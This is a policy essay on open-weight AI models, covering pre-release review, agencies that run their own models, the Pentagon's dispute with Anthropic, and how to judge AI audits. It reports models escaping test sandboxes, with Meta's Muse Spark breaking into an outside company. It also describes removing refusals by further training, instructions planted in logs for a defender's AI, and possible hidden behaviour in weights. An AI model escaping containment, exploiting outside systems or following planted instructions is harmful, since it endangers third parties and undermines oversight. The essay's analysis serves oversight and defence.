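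The main argument against review is that it would be futile. If attackers can strip out a model's safeguards, tests of the original version are weak evidence about the version they will use. If the government bans a model that fails, honest American companies will obey while criminals and foreign users keep their copies. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights spread around the world within minutes. Industry groups also stress the benefits that would be lost under restrictions. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower AI costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

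MacCarthy replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, by training them further or by training another model on their answers. This is his weakest argument, because the vendor of a closed model can watch for such attempts, close the customer's account and repair the safeguards, while the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this with a downloaded copy.

MacCarthy's case for a ban is stronger. Most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face and run large models on rented servers, and American law can reach many of the companies involved. The size of the best models also strengthens his case, because hardly anyone could run Kimi K3 at home. But a ban would work less well against smaller models, which keep improving. MacCarthy accepts that a ban would not reach users and servers abroad without international cooperation, especially with China. It would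 probably also need a new law, since the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights.

Much of the futility argument is about timing. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off. Had Anthropic published the weights, people could have kept running their copies. Özcan and colleagues write that an open-weight release can't be undone, and propose that developers release weights only after showing that they can manage the risks. A review before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because it is the last chance to keep the model out of attackers' hands if the result is bad.

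Such a review would have to assume that the safeguards will fail. Testers would measure what the model can do with its refusals removed, since some users will run it that way, and the developer would use the results to decide whether to publish the model. The futility argument is an objection to approving an open model on the grounds that it refuses harmful requests, but not to this kind of test.

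A voluntary review would still miss most of the models that prompted the debate. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source as saying that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the year to July 2026, according to figures Xinhua reported. The US government will usually have to test these models after release, or in a gap like the 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the publication of its weights.

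Testing after release can still help companies deciding whether to use the model learn which safeguards they need to add, and help those who might be attacked with it learn what to prepare for. Kimi K3's one complete attack on the simulated network is a good reason for a company with weak defences to fix them soon, because no vendor is watching for misuse when an attacker runs the model privately.

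## Running an open-weight model inside a government agency

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can decide what to use it for, what it should refuse and how long to keep the same version. No vendor can overrule those decisions or turn the model off. But the agency has to do the safety work a vendor would otherwise do, and accept a model about three to six months behind the best closed ones. It will probably also pay more unless it uses the model very heavily. The Pentagon had an obvious reason to switch to open-weight models in 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use, but it has mostly turned to other closed vendors.

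### The decisions that move to the agency

The table compares a closed model used through its vendor's ordinary service with an open-weight model on the agency's own machines. A large agency can often negotiate better terms from the vendor.

| Decision | Example of a task | Closed model, vendor's service | Open-weight model, agency's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Searching seized phones for signs of human trafficking | The vendor's usage policy may forbid it as surveillance | The law and the agency's own rules decide |
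| Refusals | Asking how a nerve agent harms the body, to plan treatment | The vendor's filters may block the question | The agency chooses the filters and can retrain a model that refuses |
| Where data goes | Summarising taxpayers' letters | The letters go to servers run by the vendor or a cloud company | The letters stay inside the agency |
| Version | Explaining in 2029 why the model flagged a benefit claim in 2027 | The vendor may have retired that version | The agency can keep the file and run the claim again |
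| Logs | Finding out whether an officer used the model to investigate a former partner | The vendor may hold some of the records and decide when to delete them | The agency decides what to record, and could record nothing |
| Modification | Translating a dialect that the model handles badly | The vendor decides whether customers may train the model further | The agency can train it on its own translations |

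To explain an old decision, the benefits office would need the original claim, the settings and the software that ran the model, as well as the weights. It therefore has to start saving the claims, settings and software in 2027.

After an agency downloads a model, the model will still refuse whatever its developer trained it to refuse until somebody changes it, and the licence may restrict some uses. The law also applies as before, so a police force that couldn't legally search a phone before it downloaded the model still can't do so afterwards.

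Some public bodies already work this way. By 2025 Argonne National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, was running Meta's Llama and other open-weight models on its own computing clusters for approved researchers. France's digital directorate, DINUM, built a set of tools called Albert on open-weight models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and let other public bodies connect their software to it. These uses are fairly uncontroversial, and a vendor would probably have allowed most of them. The main benefits are control over data and less dependence on a foreign company.

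### When the vendor's safeguards block legitimate work

The company Hugging Face provides the clearest example of the value of controlling a model's refusals. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its security team had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models. The requests contained real attack commands from the logs, and the vendors' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

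The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. AI agents using the model worked out the order of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attack data or credentials left its systems.

A government security team could easily face the same problem, since it would handle the same kind of logs. It couldn't wait several days during an attack for a vendor to approve an exception, and the law might bar it from sending the logs to an outside company.

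But the case doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was better at the analysis, because the commercial models never got to do it. The account also comes from Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models. A vendor could solve much of the problem by approving security teams in advance to use a version with fewer filters, and a government agency is better placed than most customers to get that access. Hugging Face itself writes that its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

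The permissiveness that helped Hugging Face would help an attacker too. GLM-5.2 was also less resistant to CAISI's custom hijacking attacks than American closed models were. This weakness matters here because an attacker who expects a defender to give the logs to an AI model can plant instructions in them.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model before an incident. It had staff who could set up a very large model during an emergency, and most agencies don't. If an agency's security approval takes three months, it can't respond to an attack with a model it hasn't already approved.

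### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion at length, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording, and Anthropic refused.

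According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), Amodei argued that AI wasn't yet good enough to control weapons by itself and that the law hadn't caught up with AI surveillance. President Trump responded by telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon formally declared Claude a supply chain risk and gave its staff 180 days to remove it.

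The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have so far disagreed. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation, finding it to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it couldn't punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

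On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that a company can create a supply chain risk by shaping how its product works, even with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive or subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes.

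On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in effect until the court agrees.

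### Whether the Pentagon turned to open weights

The Pentagon has taken some steps towards open-weight models. On 1 May DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight American companies, including Nvidia and a startup called Reflection AI, had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to TechSpot, the Nvidia agreement centres on the company's open Nemotron models, which the military could inspect and modify. Reflection hadn't publicly released any model when it signed, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*. A signed agreement doesn't show that anybody is using the models.

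There is more evidence of a move to other closed vendors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini. By late October, according to press reports cited by Toh and Mullins, the military was relying more on OpenAI but still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Toh and Mullins found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

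With an open-weight model, the Pentagon would not have had to negotiate with Anthropic, but it might still have faced the disruption. The government ordered its own staff to stop using Claude; Anthropic didn't switch it off. An administration could just as easily order staff to stop using a Chinese open-weight model, and they would then have to rebuild whatever they had built around it.

Open weights protect an agency from a shutdown like the one in June, when Fable 5's customers lost the hosted service for more than two weeks. Foreign governments have more reason to worry about this than the American government, because the export controls that led to the shutdown were aimed at foreign users.

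### How much a vendor can see or enforce

A vendor that hosts a model can normally monitor requests for misuse and close a customer's account, but it may be unable to do either on a classified network. In a court filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said it had no visibility, no technical ability to control Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed the model. According to S&P Global, the government didn't dispute at a hearing before Judge Lin that Anthropic couldn't alter Claude on government systems. It also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model there without the Pentagon's consent, though it said an audit was under way.

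If this is right, the Pentagon already had much of the control that open weights would have given it. Its data stayed on its own network, and the version it was using changed only if it agreed. Anthropic's limits on how the Pentagon used Claude depended on the contract, on what Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse, and on its control over the next version.

The contract was hard to enforce because Anthropic could learn of a breach only from somebody else. The Pentagon complained, among other things, that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Media reports that Anthropic put into the court record described the company raising concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's role in the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic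 would presumably not have had to ask if it could have monitored how Claude was used.

Trained refusals are harder to get around because they are built into the model. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes documents suggesting that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a system that refuses less often. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon's engineers could have removed the refusals without asking anyone.

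The appeals court gave most weight to control over new versions. Anthropic argued that it couldn't reach the deployed model, and the court replied that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". An agency that runs an open-weight model has part of the same problem. The developer can't change a copy the agency already has, but it decides what goes into the next release and whether to publish one at all. The agency can keep training the old version or switch to another developer's model, but both take time.

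### Whether a vendor should have a say

The case for government discretion is that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the state uses its tools. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supported the Pentagon in the appeals case. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argued that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". A vendor can also change its rules whenever it likes, and nobody voted for those rules. If a future company refused to support a vaccination programme or an election office, many people who admired Anthropic's stand would want the government to be able to ignore the vendor.

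The case against is that "lawful" can be a weak limit. Laws written before AI may permit things that used to be impractical. For example, a government might be allowed to collect far more information about its citizens than its staff could read, and a model could quickly process all of it. Government lawyers also often decide in private what the law permits, and a court may not consider the question for years, if ever.

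Anthropic's refusal did little to restrain the Pentagon, which found eight other suppliers within about two months, but it was more useful as a warning. Because Hegseth needed a company's agreement, the public found out that he wanted the two limits removed, and two courts examined what the government did next. If the Pentagon had been using an open-weight model, it could have changed its internal policy without giving outsiders a chance to object. That seems to me the most serious drawback of open weights in government, whether or not Anthropic chose the right limits.

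A legislature could replace this check with a better one. It could require agencies to publish a usage policy for every model they run and give notice when they loosen it. Agencies could also keep logs that their own managers can't edit, for an inspector outside the chain of command to review. The inspector could then see how the model was used, which Anthropic says it couldn't see. Congress would need to create these rules before agencies depended on the models, since an agency with complete discretion has little reason to ask for less discretion.

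### What the agency takes on

An agency that insists on open weights gives up some capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. An American agency that won't use Chinese models is therefore almost three months further behind.

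Other measurements give a similar or larger gap. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private-test figure may be the better guide for an agency, because its own work is also something no developer has trained a model on.

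The gap also grows after installation. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later because time had passed. If an agency spent six months approving it, the model would be about eight months behind on its first day of use. This hardly matters for summarising letters, but it could matter a lot for a team defending a network against people who use the newest models. Closed models need approval too, but the vendor's next version may need a shorter review.

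Running a Chinese model locally keeps prompts out of China, but the weights could still contain hidden behaviour. An embassy analyst might also get slanted answers, as CAISI did when it questioned Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese. An American model would reduce these worries, but the agency would still have to check where the file came from, who wrote the software that runs it and whether anyone altered either one.

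An agency that runs an open-weight model itself has to do the safety work that a vendor normally does, which is the easiest part of the job to overlook. It has to test the model for its own uses, build filters, watch for misuse by staff and respond when something goes wrong. A vendor with millions of customers may notice a new jailbreak and block it for everyone by the next day. An agency sees only its own traffic, so it may not learn about the jailbreak until somebody uses it there. The agency also has to recheck the safeguards whenever it trains the model further.

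### When owning the servers is cheaper

Whether an agency saves money depends mostly on how much it uses the model. Vendors charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. If F is the fixed monthly cost of running a model and p is the hosted price per million tokens, the agency breaks even at

T = F / p

where T is the number of tokens per month, in millions.

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the model's hosted price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. If four-fifths of the tokens are input, such as documents for the model to read, the average price is 0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $10, or $3.60 per million tokens.

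The fixed costs are assumptions, and an agency should replace them with its own quotes. Scaling up Solaiman and colleagues' early-2025 chip prices to a model the size of Kimi K3 gives about $1.4 million. The example uses $2.4 million, which also covers servers, networking and some spare capacity.

| Fixed cost | Assumption | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $2.4 million, replaced after four years | $50,000 |
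| Electricity, space and repairs | Flat estimate | $15,000 |
| Staff | Six specialists at $250,000 a year each, including overheads | $125,000 |
| Total | | $190,000 |

At $190,000 a month for its own model and $3.60 per million tokens for the hosted one, the agency would break even at about 53 billion tokens a month. An official who sends 20 requests a day, averaging 5,000 tokens each including the answer, would use 2.1 million tokens over 21 working days, which would cost $7.56 on the hosted service. The agency would need about 25,000 such officials to break even. With 2,000, it would pay about $15,000 a month for the hosted model and more than 12 times as much for its own.

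The break-even point is lower if the hosted alternative is more expensive. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token, which halves the break-even point to about 26 billion tokens a month. A secure government version of a hosted model may cost even more. AI agents that work for hours at a time also use far more tokens than people asking questions. If one long programming task took 50 million tokens, an agency would break even at about 1,050 such tasks a month at the cheaper model's price.

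The servers must also keep up with demand. If officials used all 53 billion tokens during office hours, the system would have to process about 87,000 tokens a second. If one set of servers could manage only half of that, it would replace $95,000 of hosted use a month and cost $65,000 to run, leaving $30,000 towards the $125,000 staff bill. The agency would need five fully used sets before owning them was cheaper than hosted use, assuming the same six people could look after all five.

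Staff are the largest cost in this example, but they do the safety work, so cutting them would be a false economy. An agency with simple tasks could save money by running a smaller model on one server, though hosted versions of small models are also cheap. For most agencies, the reason to hold the weights would have to be control over their data, the model version or what the model refuses to do.

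Agencies could share the cost through a central service, as DINUM offers in France. Ten agencies with 2,500 regular users each would reach the break-even point together, and one team could test the model for all of them. The central office would take over part of the vendor's role. It could set a usage policy that no agency could change on its own and keep the logs where the agency's managers couldn't delete them. That would restore some of the outside check, provided the central office didn't answer to the same minister as the agencies it served.

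## Judging whether an audit can be relied on

Most people who rely on an audit see only the report, and reports often leave out what they need to judge the work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models. Only seven described the testers' access or resources, and only three gave any details about selection, contracts or conflicts of interest. A reader can ask for the missing facts, and six questions cover most of them. An audit that never happened is harder to notice. In New York City, students looking for legally required audits of hiring software found them at only 18 of 391 employers.

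### Six questions to ask in order

The version tested is the first thing to check, because the wrong one can make the rest of the report irrelevant. Pell, the invented auditor, tested a copy of Heron that Larkfield had frozen a month before launch. A useful report gives the exact version, the test dates and whether the filters were on. It also names the changes that would make the result out of date, such as further training or a new filter. None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues read did this.

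The next step is to find out what the auditor left out. This is easier for readers who write down their own worries before opening the report, since a missing test is hard to notice in a long list. A hospital might list wrong doses, invented drug interactions and bad advice to distressed patients. If Pell tested only whether Heron can help with cyberattacks, the hospital would learn nothing about these risks, even from a perfect result. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain why they built a test, which risks it covers and in which settings the results apply.

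An audit's reliability also depends on who chose the auditor, who paid, and how many other audits the developer commissioned. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One of its conditions is that evaluators working inside an AI company should have no other significant business with that company. Accenture, which is to evaluate Anthropic from the inside, seems not to meet that condition because it is also a major customer of Anthropic.

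How far a clean result can be relied on depends on how much access and time the auditor had, so readers should be able to find both in the report. It also matters whether the developer could read the test questions, since an auditor who tests a closed model through the vendor's service normally reveals them to the vendor. Secure hardware may prevent this. AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini in 2026 with prompts that Google never saw, but according to the newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the method still required trusting Google for part of the set-up.

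The next question is who could change the report. Companies need a chance to correct mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a formal procedure that allows this without letting companies influence the conclusions. Readers can't tell corrections from influence unless the auditor lists the changes the company requested and says which ones it accepted. A developer can also shape a report before anyone writes it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence.

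The last thing to check is whether somebody else could repeat the tests. UK AISI reports that government testing institutes agree evaluations should be repeatable in principle. By its summary, the Canadian institute makes an exception for sensitive details such as weapons-related test data and jailbreaks. A second trusted team can still repeat tests that involve those details.

A missing answer doesn't prove that the audit was bad, but the reader should ask the auditor for it and rely on the report less if the auditor refuses. How much less depends on what the model will be used for, because an office that wants to summarise letters can accept gaps that a hospital can't.

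### Audit cards and AEF-1

One tool that can help with these questions is the audit card, a standard form for the facts a reader needs to interpret an audit. Staufer and colleagues based it on 25 earlier papers and refined it after interviewing ten experts, some of whom said people mostly judge evaluators informally, by reputation. The card has six headings, and the auditor should also justify the choices made, state the assumptions behind them and acknowledge the limits of the findings.

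Staufer and colleagues scored each of the 20 reports heading by heading, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account.

| Heading on the card | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the auditors tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who reviewed the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors are | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
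| How they were selected and paid | 0.15 |

No report got full marks under either of the last two headings. The reports from METR and the British institute scored zero on selection and pay, so the problem isn't limited to developers writing about their own models. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may be better. But *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a reporting format, still found systematic gaps.

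The scores measure openness, not quality. An auditor who admits that nobody reviewed the work, and explains why, can get full marks for that heading. Filling in a card also takes time that a small team might prefer to spend on testing. If the auditor hasn't completed a card, a reader can still fill one in while reading the audit and ask the auditor to fill in the gaps.

AEF-1 is stricter because it sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025 as a standard with a checklist. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. As Adan and colleagues summarise the conditions, evaluators must at least be able to send the model any query they like, and should ideally see its internals. They need enough time, and enough computing power to explore and rerun tests. They must also control the scope, the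 methods and how they present the results. Pell's first audit of Heron would probably fail on scope, because Larkfield decided what Pell could test.

The checklist's employment question covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman gives a real example of the gap this leaves. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so a careful reader could still have learned of the talks. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. A reader could ask an auditor about the same period and about pending job offers.

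AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI announced in November that Goodfire, an AI research company, would assess it from the inside, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but allow the assessment. Bak-Coleman doesn't have evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Two American heart associations handle such conflicts sensibly by letting experts with ties to a competing drug company discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected.

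The organisations that wrote AEF-1 also apply it to themselves. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's twelve members are closely tied to the AI industry and to the same group of donors. That is a good reason to read the auditor's answers to the checklist, not just note that it was completed.

### New York City's missing audits

Under New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The law has a problem that readers can't detect from individual audit reports.

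The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city makes employers publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

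Wright and colleagues couldn't conclude that the 373 employers without a published audit had broken the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a person's conclusion. Each employer decides whether its own software qualifies and doesn't have to tell anyone its decision. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have decided that its recruiters still have the final say, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

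The same discretion could skew the set of published audits, nearly all of which reported ratios above 0.8. The software may be that fair, but an employer with a bad result could also decide that the law didn't apply to it and publish nothing.

The city's enforcement didn't fill the gap. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the Office of the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Candidates can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

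Outsiders discovered the failure by going back and counting. They could have learned much more from a public list of employers that use such software, including those that consider themselves exempt and why. Illinois's law on AI developers leaves less room for this problem because coverage depends on revenue and training computation, which a state can check more easily than how much a recruiter relies on a score. But a register of auditors, like the one California is planning, won't show which companies never hired an auditor.

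### When the auditor causes the accident

Irregular, the security firm that tested Kimi K3, also tested the hacking abilities of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. The model was supposed to have no internet access during the test, but a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment gave it access. The model then exploited a security flaw at a company that Meta didn't name, according to the French news report *L'IA «Muse Spark» de Meta a exploité une faille de sécurité*. MacCarthy adds that the model altered the company's internal systems. Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August 2026, nearly four weeks after it had opened the model to the public.

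*Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed its testing partner, Irregular. Meta has an obvious interest in doing so. Even if its account is accurate, Meta could have checked the test environment before letting Irregular run the model there.

Somebody should check the test results again after a mistake like this, though they may still be right. A model with internet access could look up a solution or attack the wrong computer, and its score would then measure something the auditor didn't intend.

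The usual security terms in an audit contract might not have prevented the breach. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists measures such as company-managed devices, limited permissions, staff vetting and activity logs. These mostly protect the developer's secrets from the auditor, but the company that Muse Spark broke into wasn't part of the test. To protect outsiders, someone who didn't build the test environment should try to reach the internet from it before anybody loads the model. The auditor should also monitor outgoing traffic during the test, and the contract should specify who warns a victim and how quickly.

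Somebody also has to check that auditors follow such rules. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. They model it on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Such a body should inspect test environments as well as recheck results. Until one exists, readers can ask auditors to disclose their accidents. They shouldn't automatically prefer an auditor that reports none, because it may not have looked for any.

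Testing open weights carries the same risk. MacCarthy cites security researchers who found that Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. An agency that tests such a model on its own machines has to contain it without a developer's help.

### Two reports side by side

In this invented example, a hospital is choosing between two models and has one report on each. For the first report, Pell audited Heron again, on better terms than before. For the second, a government agency tested Tern, an open-weight model from the company Ashby, without contacting Ashby.

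| Question | Pell's report on Heron | The agency's report on Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | The launch version, which Larkfield has since updated twice | A file the hospital can download and identify by its hash |
| What was out of scope? | Medical advice | Medical advice, and Ashby's hosted service |
| Who chose the auditor? | Larkfield, which also paid | Nobody outside the agency; taxpayers paid |
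| What access and time? | Eight weeks, with filters on and off, plus logs, internal test reports and interviews | Four months with the weights, but nothing from inside Ashby |
| Who could edit the report? | Larkfield could remove trade secrets; Pell lists 14 changes it requested and 9 that Pell accepted | The agency's own managers; Ashby saw nothing before publication |
| Can others repeat the tests? | Only if Larkfield agrees | Yes, except for 30 weapons questions that the agency withheld |

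Pell could find out how Larkfield behaves. The internal reports showed that Larkfield had run its cyberattack test three times and published only the lowest score. The logs contained dangerous requests that the filters had missed, and an engineer told Pell that the release committee had met a day after the launch. The agency can't learn anything like this about Ashby, however long it studies Tern's weights.

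The agency's findings are much easier to confirm than Pell's. A university ran the public tests on the same file and got nearly the same results. Nobody can do that for Heron, because Larkfield no longer offers the version that Pell tested. The agency also trained Tern further for a few hours, after which Tern refused only 5% of dangerous requests, down from 90%. Pell needed Larkfield's permission to try this on Heron and didn't get it.

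The hospital should be careful when it compares the scores. Heron solved 31 of 200 cyberattack tasks with its filters on and 46 with them off. Tern, which comes without filters, solved 38 of the same tasks. Heron therefore looks safer than Tern when its filters are on and more dangerous when they are off. With only 200 tasks, though, differences this small could be due to chance.

Neither auditor tested medical advice, which is the hospital's main concern, so the hospital will have to do that itself or pay somebody else to. It can test Tern on its own machines and keep using the version it tested. It can test Heron through a customer account if the terms allow, but it would have to repeat the tests after each update. It should also ask Larkfield which of Pell's recommendations the company has followed, and ask Ashby to let an auditor see its training data. Larkfield is more likely to cooperate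 because it wants the hospital's subscription, while Ashby may earn nothing when the hospital downloads Tern.
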